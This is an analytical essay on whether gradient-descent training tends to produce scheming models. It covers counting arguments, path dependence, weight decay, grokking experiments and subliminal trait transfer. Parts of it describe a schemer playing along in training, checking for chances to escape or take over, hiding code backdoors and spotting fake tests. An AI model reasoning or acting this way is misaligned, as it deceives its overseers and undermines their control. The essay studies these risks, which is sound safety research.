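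The ranking of motivations compares the behaviour each would cause, so it uses only the loss on outputs. How a pattern gains influence depends on the gradient, which can strengthen two patterns by different amounts even if they produce the same behaviour. Suppose two patterns in one network both push towards an action that earns a reward. Each adds an activation times a weight to the action's score, and on this input the activation is 1 for an honest drive and 0.2 for a chain of scheming reasoning. A training step increases each weight in proportion to its activation, so it raises the honest drive's contribution 25 times as much (1² against 0.2²). If the scheming reasoning were more active, its contribution would grow more.

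### From many possible schemers to a likely one

Equal loss doesn't determine which model training will produce. The simplest way to argue for an answer is to count the possible models of each kind. Xu and Hubinger both use an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to find out what it asks and do that. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, follows it because he fears hell, and may otherwise care about anything at all. There is one Jesus and there are a few Luthers, but there are endless possible Pascals.

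The most careful treatment is Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), the report to which Belrose and Pope were responding. Carlsmith considers a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores an action's results. To do well without scheming, the model must want coins in this episode, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want nearly anything beyond the episode, as long as playing along is a good way to get it. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among high-scoring models, and other things equal, we should expect a schemer.

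What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual high-scoring model. He does not rely on this argument. The classes of models differ in ways that might matter to training, so SGD may favor some over others. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't conclude that he probably ate Chinese food just because his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

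Carlsmith also supposes that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and that each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals at least in half. Then 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the odds, and Carlsmith's rough understanding is that a very large model may receive more than a million updates. But if schemers and honest models score equally, the extra steps will select against schemers only if something else in training favours honest models.

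Carlsmith finds the hazy version of the counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer with high reward, so without a strong reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The argument still depends on the number of goals that lead to scheming. For example, the possibility that a model plays along because it wants its developers to get raises deserves little weight, since only one odd goal leads to that behavior. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. After weighing many other considerations, Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks and aware of its situation.

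The counting argument uses the output-only loss to establish that the candidate models tie, then assumes that each is equally likely. It does not use the gradient. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to add more information. The first considers only effects on reward. A schemer's simpler goal might take up fewer weights, leaving more for the task and so lowering the loss. The second supposes that SGD prefers simpler models even when the loss is equal, which is a claim about inductive bias.

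### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope's main reply is that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that adds two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers, which leaves about 10 to the power of 430 million functions that get all the training problems right. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all other problems. By a binomial estimate, the share that gets at least half of the remaining problems right is about one in 10 to the power of 185 million. Yet networks trained this way do generalise, and wider networks, which can represent more bad functions, usually generalise better.

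Networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on the test data, where chance is 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though the bad networks were close to it in weight space. Counting the networks that fit the training data therefore gives a very poor account of which ones SGD finds.

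Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the rule only to variables that explain the others. That might rescue the counting of goals if goals explain behaviour, but Belrose and Pope think that goals are summaries of behaviour. Their objection to this version of the rule therefore depends on their view of goals.

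Commenters under the essay answer that the parody should count settings of the weights, because those are what SGD moves through. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. In a network described by 20 bits, a function that depends on only 5 of them leaves 15 free and so has 32,768 settings, while one that depends on 15 has 32. Memorising 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short procedure for addition needs. Counting weight settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add.

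The commenters say the same count still favours schemers. A program that begins "the goal is" and then reads whatever happens to be stored next is shorter than one that spells out "the goal is helpfulness", and a capable planner will behave well in training whatever goal it picks up. This argument requires the model to have something like a separate place where its goal is stored. It also requires the model to plan well enough to scheme already, since a weak model with a random goal would earn low reward. The commenter who makes the case in most detail accepts that the extra computation scheming takes counts against it, but thinks the effect may be tiny.

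Another commenter asks what counting contributes once possible goals are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. The commenter also points to the coin game, where randomising the coin's position in a couple of percent of episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent did not learn one. Defenders of counting reply that the agent was much too weak to scheme, so its goals still affected its score.

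The parody succeeds against the strict argument, which Carlsmith states but sets aside. Belrose and Pope also aim it at the hazy version, since for years researchers found it natural to expect overfitting and were wrong. It has less force there because researchers found an explanation for why training avoids overfitting and could confirm it by testing networks on new data, whereas a schemer would pass such tests. Carlsmith replied that if there is active evidence that SGD disfavours schemers, it is worth arguing for directly. Much then depends on measuring which solutions training tends to produce among those that fit equally well.

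### Hubinger's two stories

Critics also make arguments based on how training proceeds. Carlsmith's report separates arguments about the final properties of models, such as counting arguments, from arguments about the path SGD takes. The path would not matter if SGD always reached the kind of model it favours most.

Hubinger is unsure whether the early steps of training affect the final model, and so gives a separate account for each possibility. If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happens early on. If it is high, the same setup can produce very different models depending on the early steps. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible.

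In the low-path-dependence argument, a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. Every high-scoring model needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so the models differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. A Jesus model has to store everything the developers want. A Luther model has to store a reliable pointer to what they want. A Pascal model needs only the simplest long-term goal and works out the rest as it runs. As the developers' aims grow more complicated, the Jesus and Luther models take longer to describe, but the Pascal model does not. Hubinger grants that the Pascal model is slower, because it has to reason from its goal to the need to behave as the developers want.

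In this story, the output-only loss leaves the models tied and an inductive bias towards simplicity breaks the tie. The order of training steps doesn't matter. But Xu points out that by the time a model knows enough to scheme, it probably already has a fairly complicated goal, and there seems to be no route of small improvements from there to a very simple one. Xu therefore thinks simplicity slightly favours Luther.

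In the high-path-dependence story, a model starts with rough proxies, like running right for the coin. Training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. Returns from improving the proxies diminish quickly because, as Xu notes, a proxy that agrees with the true objective in 99% of cases is corrected in only one case out of a hundred. Eventually the model's understanding of what the developers want is more accurate than its proxies. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang, and closing it would raise the reward.

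Gradient descent could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want, but an exact pointer is hard to learn, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother but sometimes follows a farmer. Hubinger thinks it is easier to stretch the proxies into long-term goals. A model that understands training and has the goal of collecting gold coins for ever will use everything it knows about the developers' wishes to survive until it can collect the coins. From then on, its score is the same whether its goal is coins, stamps or paperclips, so no gradient changes the goal except through regularisation such as weight decay. The critics call this crystallisation.

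In Hubinger's story, gradients through the model's internals must first move it from proxies to long-term goals. The loss, which depends only on outputs, then explains why those goals persist. Even this second stage is open to doubt because, as Carlsmith observes, a goal with no effect on behaviour might drift under other pressures, which would weaken the schemer's reason to play along.

### Proxy goals and the nearest maximum-reward goal

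Carlsmith divides the path arguments by where the long-term goal comes from. In the proxy-goal story, a long-term goal arises for ordinary reasons and leads to scheming. A model trained to get gold coins might learn "get coins over all time" because it doesn't yet know that other episodes exist. Once it has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works, it sees that playing along is the best way to get coins later. Goals do not obviously come with a time limit. For example, a model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still care whether a problem gets solved after the five minutes are up.

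Training does push against long-term goals while the model is unaware that it is being trained. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges mathematicians to solve the problem in the next century, it gets no reward. Developers can also deliberately offer a choice between a coin now and more coins later, then penalise the wrong choice. But Carlsmith notes that the tests may not be varied enough, that developers may not know when the model becomes aware, and that a model that has read most of the internet may be close to awareness before the tests begin. A goal can also become long-term after the model becomes aware, when it can recognise the offer as a test. In this story, the gradient matters before the model starts to scheme, because the proxy goal has to earn enough reward to survive. Afterwards, the story relies on the loss depending only on outputs.

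Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* describes a "nearest max-reward goal" story. In this story, the model becomes aware of its situation while it has a short-term goal that earns less than full reward, such as following its curiosity within each episode. SGD then changes that goal to the nearest one that earns full reward. Since so many goals lead to scheming, one of them is probably close, and removing the goal's time limit looks like a small edit. This is a counting argument about the goals near one model's current goal. It depends on the gradient at every step, because "near" means "in the direction that the gradient favours".

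Honest goals may also be close to the model's current goals, because earlier training has already pushed the model towards what the developers reward. A model that wants round gold things may need only a small correction to want gold coins, and a slightly wrong idea of honesty may be easier to correct than to turn into a plan for taking power. Carlsmith thinks this advantage grows if the model has many tangled habits and no separable goal, because turning it into a schemer would mean redirecting all of them. However, honest goals compete with all the nearby schemer goals at once.

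### Why a slightly longer-term goal earns nothing

The most serious objection to the nearest-goal story is that gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and each step from a short-term goal to a scheming one must raise the reward. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mostly wants to spend the next few days with his family. No tiny change to his synapses would make him someone who plans for the distant future.

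Suppose training has 1,000 episodes left, and a model cares about the next h episodes. Playing along with training puts the model at some disadvantage now and benefits it only when training ends. If h is 1, 2 or 500, that benefit comes too late for the model to care about, so its behaviour and reward stay the same. They change only when h reaches about 1,000 and scheming becomes worthwhile. The slope of reward with respect to h is therefore zero at h = 1. It may even be negative, because a model that cares about the next two episodes will sometimes sacrifice reward in this one. A commenter under Xu's post similarly argues that unless a model is already deceptive, caring about future reward has a neutral or harmful effect on its training performance.

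The commenter adds that scheming needs situational awareness as well as long-term goals. If the benefit of scheming is roughly the product of the two, it provides no gradient toward either one while the other is absent, just as a weight in the four-weight model has no effect when its partner is zero. Awareness can still grow for other reasons, since it helps with predicting text about machine learning and with acting in the world, but long-term goals have no such obvious source.

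This objection relies only on the internal gradient. It would not apply to a procedure that tried out whole goals and kept the best, because that procedure could go straight from h = 1 to h = 2,000. Millidge used the same restriction to argue that a hostile circuit cannot defend itself, so the optimists' understanding of gradient descent also implies limits on how a schemer could arise.

Carlsmith calls the objection relatively strong but does not rely on it. Networks have an enormous number of weights, and intuitions about what small improvements can reach in such spaces are unreliable. People once thought, for example, that eyes could not evolve by small steps. Training might also reach scheming by a route on which each small step raises reward. Suppose a long-term curiosity drive has already formed among a model's many other drives and steers 1% of its decisions. If the old proxies earn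 0.8 per decision and playing along earns 1, raising that share to 2% raises the average reward from 0.802 to 0.804. Each further increase raises it again, so the gradient points toward strengthening the drive. The gradient would also strengthen an honest drive that earned 1 per decision, and which of the two grew faster would depend on how strongly each was already active. The route also requires a long-term drive to form before scheming has reinforced it, which is why Carlsmith counts such cases as closer to the proxy-goal story.

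## Whether gradients change computation that leaves the scored output unchanged

A network can do computation that doesn't affect any output its developers score. For example, a model might make a plan for later on every training input and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Pope and Belrose expect gradient descent to break up such computation and put the weights to better use. Critics expect it to survive, because the loss is the same with or without it. A network with three weights is enough to show what the gradient does.

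### A main circuit and a side circuit

Let the output be

f = c·x + v·h, where h = max(0, w·z)

The weight c is the main circuit, which passes the input x to the output. The side circuit takes in another input, z, through the weight w, computes h, and passes h on through the weight v. Because h comes from a ReLU, it is zero whenever w·z is negative. In every training example x is 1 and the target is 1, so the error signal e is f − 1. The chain rule gives these gradient entries:

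for c: e·x

for v: e·h

for w: e·v·z when the unit is on, and 0 when it is off

The table follows one training step, with a learning rate of 0.1, from four different starting points.

| Side circuit | z in training | Start: c, w, v | Output | Error | w, v after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −1 | 0.8, 1, 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| Disconnected | 1 | 0.8, 1, 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1, 0.02 |
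| Harmful | 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.975, 0.45 |
| Helpful | 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.004, 0.41 |

The silent circuit gets no gradient, however large the error is. Training raises c until the output is right and leaves w and v unchanged. If z is 1 in some later situation, the circuit adds 0.5 to an output that was correct without it.

The disconnected circuit computes h = 1 on every example, but v is zero, so h doesn't affect the output. The gradient for w is therefore zero, but the gradient for v is nonzero because raising v would reduce the error. After one step v is 0.02, and from then on w has a nonzero gradient as well. If training continues in very small steps until the error is gone, each circuit ends up supplying about half of the missing 0.2. The disconnected circuit comes to affect the output only if h tends to be active when the output needs correcting in one particular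 direction. If the errors that accompany h cancel out over the data, v stays near zero.

Training shrinks both weights of the harmful circuit, much as it shrinks the hostile circuit in Millidge's argument, and increases both weights of the helpful circuit. Once the output reaches 1, the error is zero and the helpful circuit stops changing.

### Which parts of a schemer the gradient weakens

As Samin objected, training preserves a plan that helps a model score well. In the table's terms, a schemer's reasoning about what the graders want is a helpful circuit. The claim that gradients find and remove hidden plans holds only for harmful circuits.

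Other parts of a schemer could be idle. Instructions for what to do after a takeover are not used until there is an opportunity. A check for whether the opportunity has come may run on every input, but if it can affect the output only when its result is positive, and the result is never positive in training, the loss produces no gradient through it. Samin makes the related point that nobody knows how to write a loss function that removes weights because of what they might do in the future.

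Some of a schemer's computation would lower its reward. Carlsmith points out that a schemer may sabotage its work before it escapes human control, for example by putting backdoors into code, and that training will penalize this to the extent that it lowers the reward. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, expects gradient descent to push against half-formed plans too, since slightly longer-term goals can lower a model's reward. The claim that gradients act against scheming is therefore strongest before a plan is complete.

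Developers can also try to train on inputs that activate a silent circuit, so that it worsens the scored output and gradients can change it. Fake opportunities to misbehave are meant to do this. The method works on a circuit that responds to a fixed cue if developers find the cue, but a capable schemer might recognise that the opportunity is fake and keep the circuit silent.

### Reusing a plan's weights

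Optimists can accept these four cases and still argue that even a plan that doesn't raise the loss takes up weights that could be lowering it, so training will eventually repurpose them. This is true only under certain conditions.

There must still be some loss to reduce, as there nearly always is in text prediction.

Capacity also has to be scarce. If a network has spare weights that could do the new task, gradient descent can use those and leave the plan unchanged. Large language models could probably use more capacity, since larger ones generally reach a lower loss. But Carlsmith estimates that a model with a trillion weights needs at most a million of them to represent a concept such as honesty. If a schemer's goal needs about as few, repurposing them would free very little capacity.

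Finally, there has to be a downhill route from the old use to the new one, and the silent circuit in the table has none. Its network returns 0.8 and has a loss of 0.02. Changing w from 1 to −0.4 would turn the unit on, add the missing 0.2, and bring the loss to zero. But the loss stays at 0.02 all the way from w = 1 to w = 0, so the slope at the starting point is zero and gradient descent doesn't move w. Millidge notes that a hostile circuit could last through a whole training run in an extremely flat region, and suggests optimisers that correct for flatness. These magnify small slopes, but they don't help when the slope is exactly zero.

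Reusing weights doesn't always remove their old function either. Suppose a unit adds v·(p·z + q·y) to the output, where z is the cue for a hidden plan and is 0 throughout training. A new task requires the unit to add 1 whenever y is 1. The unit starts with p = 1, q = 0 and v = 0.5. With very small steps and no other circuit helping, training ends at q = 0.94 and v = 1.06. The unit now does the new task, but p has not changed, and the unit's response to z has grown from 0.5 to 1.06. Training would have corrected that response if the new task had also involved z.

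Critics also object more generally that most of the abilities a schemer needs are useful for ordinary tasks. A model that writes software or runs a research project has to set subgoals, predict how people will react and notice when conditions change, and scheming uses the same abilities. Some optimists argue that trained language models have no machinery for betrayal because they contain no elaborate machinery that their data did not call for, but ordinary tasks do call for planning. The part that serves only the plot may be little more than a goal and a few inferences from it. If so, removing it would free much less capacity than "the neural circuitry needed to make the secret murder plot" suggests, which weakens the opportunity-cost argument.

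### What the extra reasoning costs

Scheming also takes computation each time the model runs. Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts. The model has to conclude that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check, often and accurately enough, whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also tries to undermine its developers in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

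People who worry most about scheming tend to think that all this is easy for a capable model. Carlsmith agrees that the conclusion about playing along is probably easy to reach, but he is less sure about the checks, at least for models only somewhat above human level. He compares the model to a person planning a crime in a country where the police watch everyone, control much of the information people receive and keep setting traps. A model that checks too little may miss its chance while humans make progress on safety, but checking too much takes attention away from its task, which training may penalize.

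Sabotage takes even more work. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act like any other employee, but one who damaged the project also had to hide the damage. Lying is also harder than telling the truth, because the liar has to invent details and keep them consistent. A model can avoid this extra work by not sabotaging anything until it can escape, but until then it would be doing useful work for its developers, perhaps including work on catching schemers.

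Carlsmith tries to weigh the extra reasoning that scheming requires against the benefit of a simpler goal, the main advantage critics claim for schemers. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and supposes that a schemer needs at least ten of them to conclude that it should play along. If work on the task can't begin until those steps are complete, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. The simpler goal saves at most the million weights mentioned above, or 0.0001% of a trillion. The share of computation used is a thousand times the share of weights saved, so Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the simpler goal, though he calls the calculation initial and hazy.

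One percentage is a share of computation and the other a share of weights, and nobody has established how their effects on training compare. The calculation also assumes that the model reasons about its goal before starting the task. If it can do both in parallel, or remember its conclusion from earlier, the overhead is smaller. This also affects whether the gradient responds. Extra reasoning is harmful, in the table's sense, if it delays the task and makes the answer worse. If it fits into capacity the task doesn't need, it is idle, and plain gradient descent doesn't change it.

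Carlsmith also considers a disadvantage that comes from motivation. Suppose two equally clever people stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to buy paperclips. The one who loves it may do better because they have many small tastes and habits suited to the work. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative, because people with purely practical motives often work very effectively.

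Any of these differences might be too small to affect which model training produces. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how loosely training optimises, and notes that the length of a model's scratchpad, or when developers stop training, could easily matter more than 0.1% of its computation. Models that reason in text before answering have much more room for extra computation than the one in Carlsmith's example. A few extra sentences don't lower a model's score unless developers limit or penalise length, or read the reasoning and object to it.

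Developers could reduce slack by putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation or building traps that take more thought to detect, though they would lose some performance. Hubinger is pessimistic about this approach. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of that argument, explains that models pushed to use less computation would probably not be competitive. Carlsmith thinks that even a modest push towards speed might be enough if the drawbacks of scheming are much larger than its benefits.

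### The secret desire

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that the opportunity-cost argument does not apply to human brains. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it despite the millions of thoughts in the meantime. Byrnes asks where the argument goes wrong.

Byrnes's tentative explanation is that brains edit desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward by comparing it with what happens a moment later. Byrnes considers this much cruder than gradient descent. If that is right, the example is a warning about AI systems that learn as brains do, but it doesn't settle whether gradient descent would remove the same desire from a language model.

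In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose asks why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how we know that it isn't doing so. Belrose adds that desires have many causes, including the reward circuitry. These are fair questions about the brain, and nobody in the exchange offers evidence on how long unused desires last. They also apply to gradient descent. If there is no particular reason for a learning process to overwrite a desire that never affects behaviour, the essay needs to explain why gradient descent would.

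The three-weight network suggests that Byrnes's explanation may not be needed. A desire that never changes an action resembles a silent or disconnected circuit, and exact gradients would also leave a silent circuit unchanged. The crudeness of the brain's learning would then matter only for desires that affect behaviour. A network might also have a separate force, which the brain may lack, that acts on weights whether or not they affect an output.

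### How weight decay acts on idle circuits

A silent circuit gets no gradient from the loss to counteract weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, each of its weights shrinks by 0.1% per step, halving about every 690 steps and falling to 0.25% of its starting value after 6,000. The circuit's response to its cue is the product of two weights, so it fades twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.1, each weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve, which is slow but still matters in a run of a million steps.

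These rates depend on the optimiser. Adam, which is widely used, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) points out that if developers add the decay to the gradient before this division, a unit with almost no gradient of its own still gets a full-size update, which mostly shrinks its weights. Idle weights then disappear quickly even when the decay coefficient is small. The variant AdamW applies the decay separately, and the rates in the previous paragraph are for AdamW.

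By contrast, when a circuit helps produce the right output, the loss gradient pushes its weights up while decay pulls them down. If several circuits could produce that output, decay affects which of them ends up contributing most to it. The best-known account of this comes from research on grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but fails on new data until it has trained for much longer.

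*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that computes a general rule. Both give the right answers in training, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which favours larger raw scores, while weight decay penalises larger weights. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces higher scores from smaller weights, and weakens the other. The memorising circuit dominates early on only because the network learns it faster.

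The paper first demonstrates this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising. The network scales each table by a product of two weights, as in the four-weight model, and the general table starts with a very small partner weight so that it grows slowly. The general table needs half as much weight norm (the overall size of the weights) as the memorising one for the same output. It eventually takes over, and the network groks. When the general table is less efficient than the memorising one, it never grows. When both tables learn at the same speed, the network does well on new data from the start.

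The paper proves that when a more efficient circuit takes over, the less efficient one may disappear or only shrink, depending on how fast outputs grow as weights grow. With the simulation's settings, doubling a table's output multiplies its decay penalty by about 3.2, so the total penalty is lowest with a mix of eight parts general to one part memorising. In a deeper network, where doubling an output might multiply the penalty by only 1.6, the total is lowest when the efficient circuit is used alone.

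The main experiments train small one-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible input pairs, and the weight decay coefficient is 1. In one run, the network had memorised its training set by step 200, when the weight norm was at its highest. By step 1,500, the general circuit gave larger scores than the memorising circuit. The loss on new sums started to fall around step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits grew stronger while the total norm fell. Varma and colleagues suggest that training may have been removing irrelevant weights, as weight decay should do to weights the network doesn't use.

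Varma and colleagues also predicted that below some dataset size, memorising should be more efficient than a general rule, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example and a general rule doesn't. They took networks that had learned modular addition from all the sums and continued training them on a small subset. The networks still answered every training question correctly, but their accuracy on the other sums fell sharply, in many runs to almost nothing. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the dataset size at which this happened. Training had dismantled a circuit that made no mistakes, because one with less weight could fit the remaining data.

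This is good evidence for a version of the opportunity-cost argument in which efficiency, measured in weight norm, decides what survives. It is less reassuring about schemers. Memorising requires larger weights as the data grow, but a schemer, like the general rule, works out the right answer to each new example. Weight decay would favour an honest model over a schemer only if the honest one could do equally well with smaller weights, and nobody has measured that. Varma and colleagues caution that real networks combine many circuits, which makes efficiency harder to define.

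### Later tests of the theory

Later experiments confirm that weight decay affects grokking but cast doubt on how much it explains. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. About 20% of runs grokked without decay, 27% with a coefficient of 0.01 and 90% with 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, no runs grokked and the networks barely learned anything. Decay strong enough to remove idle weights quickly can also prevent useful ones from forming.

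Varma and colleagues already knew that networks sometimes grok without decay, though more slowly, and suggested that gradient descent itself also pushes networks towards efficient circuits, but more weakly. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and reject decay as the main cause. They trained networks on 20% of the sums modulo 107, and none generalised in 30,000 iterations, with or without decay. When a network also learned to match the output probabilities of a teacher that had grokked addition modulo 113, it generalised even without decay, and its weight norm rose. Generalisation therefore does not require shrinking weights. But the teacher's probabilities add information to the loss, so the error signal itself pushed the network towards the general rule. In the same paper, networks trained on 30% of the sums with no teacher generalised with decay,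 but did not generalise without it within 15,000 iterations.

Weight decay may matter less once a network has learned the general rule. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) continued training a network that had grokked a bracket-matching task, and removing decay lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. The grokked network's weights moved a long way with almost no change in the outputs, which the paper attributes to decay compressing the same computation into a different form. So training can reorganise a network's internals while its behaviour stays almost the same, but the experiment gives no reason to think the reorganised computation has a different purpose.

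Very long training without weight decay can also make a network worse on new data. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks that had grokked lost their ability to handle new data after about ten million steps on the original training set. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) found that weight decay reduces this collapse but does not prevent it. So unscored behaviour can change late in training even when training accuracy stays almost perfect.

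For a schemer, weight decay would matter most if the model stopped using its goal. Carlsmith suggests that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" and act on it directly, without repeating the reasoning each time. SGD might then reinforce the stored rule, because it produces good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it. In terms of the three-weight network, the goal would have changed from a helpful circuit to an idle one, and if it had weights of its own, decay would gradually shrink them. A model that worked out the conclusion each time would keep using its goal, so the gradient would maintain it, but the model would have to do the extra reasoning on every input.

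## How far an update from scored outputs reaches into the rest of the model

A circuit that never affects a scored output gets no gradient from the loss, but few parts of a large network are that isolated. Most weights help to produce many different outputs, so a step that corrects one output usually changes others that nobody scored. The neural tangent kernel gives the size of that change for one small step. Since 2025, researchers have measured these changes over whole training runs and found that training on lists of numbers can change a model's favourite animal, and that training on insecure code can make a model hostile to people. Optimists expect good behaviour in training to shape the whole model, which requires updates to reach this far. But in many of these experiments the update had effects that no developer would want.

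### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on those sequences, and the student came to prefer owls too. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset.)

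*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue a list of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest, without the instruction. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. As a control, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also trained students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction.

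Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. As Madl states it, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of sensitivities of the scored outputs at the shared starting weights. For the squared loss and small changes,

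teacher's outputs − student's outputs = J·Δ

student's step = η × Jᵀ·(J·Δ)

(student's step)·Δ = η × (J·Δ)·(J·Δ) ≥ 0

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The sensitivities turn the teacher's change in weights into a difference in outputs, and the chain rule uses the same sensitivities to turn that difference into a change in the student's weights. The last line measures how far the student's step points in the teacher's direction. It is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

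A network with one shared weight a shows why a student's starting point matters. Suppose the main output is 2a, a spare output is 3a, and the teacher and student both start with a = 1. Training on the main output raises the teacher's a to 1.1, which also raises its spare output from 3 to 3.3. The student trains only to match 3.3 on the spare output. Its error is −0.3 and the output's sensitivity to a is 3, so with a learning rate of 0.05 its a rises by 0.045. Its main output rises from 2 to 2.09, towards the teacher's 2.2, although the student's loss didn't include that output. A student with a different starting point has a spare output of −3a, which must rise from −3 to 3.3. Because the sensitivity is now −3, the same update rule lowers a by 0.945. The loss falls, but the main output drops to 0.11, far from the teacher's.

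The theorem also allows the student not to move at all, which happens if the teacher's change in weights leaves the scored outputs unchanged, so that J·Δ is zero. A hidden goal could therefore pass to a student this way only if it shifted the teacher's choice of words or numbers, though the shift could be too slight for any reader to spot. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, warn that a student could therefore inherit misaligned behaviour from data that contain none.

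### Beyond a single step

The theorem holds close to the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. At first, a larger change in the teacher strengthens the signal, but it can also shrink the part of that change the student can recover.

Kitkana and Arora studied training over many steps in the digit-recognition experiment that Madl also used, where the student learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. With three spare outputs, students averaged 55% accuracy on real digits over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. On 78% of steps, the training gradient pointed in a direction that also improved digit recognition. The training and digit-recognition gradients were nearly at right angles,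 with an average cosine of only 0.0075, but their small agreement accumulated during training.

To check that this agreement caused the transfer, they removed from each step the part that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy on digits fell to 10%, and the student learned to match the spare outputs just as well as before. They also tried a published defence that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training and then gradually relaxes this constraint. It reduced the agreement early on but left accuracy at 49%. Removing the harmful part of the update works much better, but a developer has to know the trait in advance to compute that part.

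How well the skill transfers also depends on the inputs and the number of spare outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the kernel that links the spare outputs to the digit outputs through the layers they share. With few spare outputs, the kernel passes on only a few of the features the teacher learned. Random noise transfers the skill better than real images do because it activates all the shared features, while real images activate fewer.

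### What carries the trait in a language model

The mechanism in language models is more contested. Blank and colleagues argue that the trait is transferred mostly through a single steering vector, a fixed direction that can be added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. In their account, an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher roughly like such a vector, and fine-tuning produces a similar one in the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. The vector's strength also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer, and the four preferences it could not induce did not transfer.

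Nief and colleagues give more weight to the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose rank limits how many independent directions it can change. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the questions. In one test, a student named wolves 50% of the time with the standard instruction it had seen in training and 13% of the time with no instruction. The untrained model's rate was about 9%.

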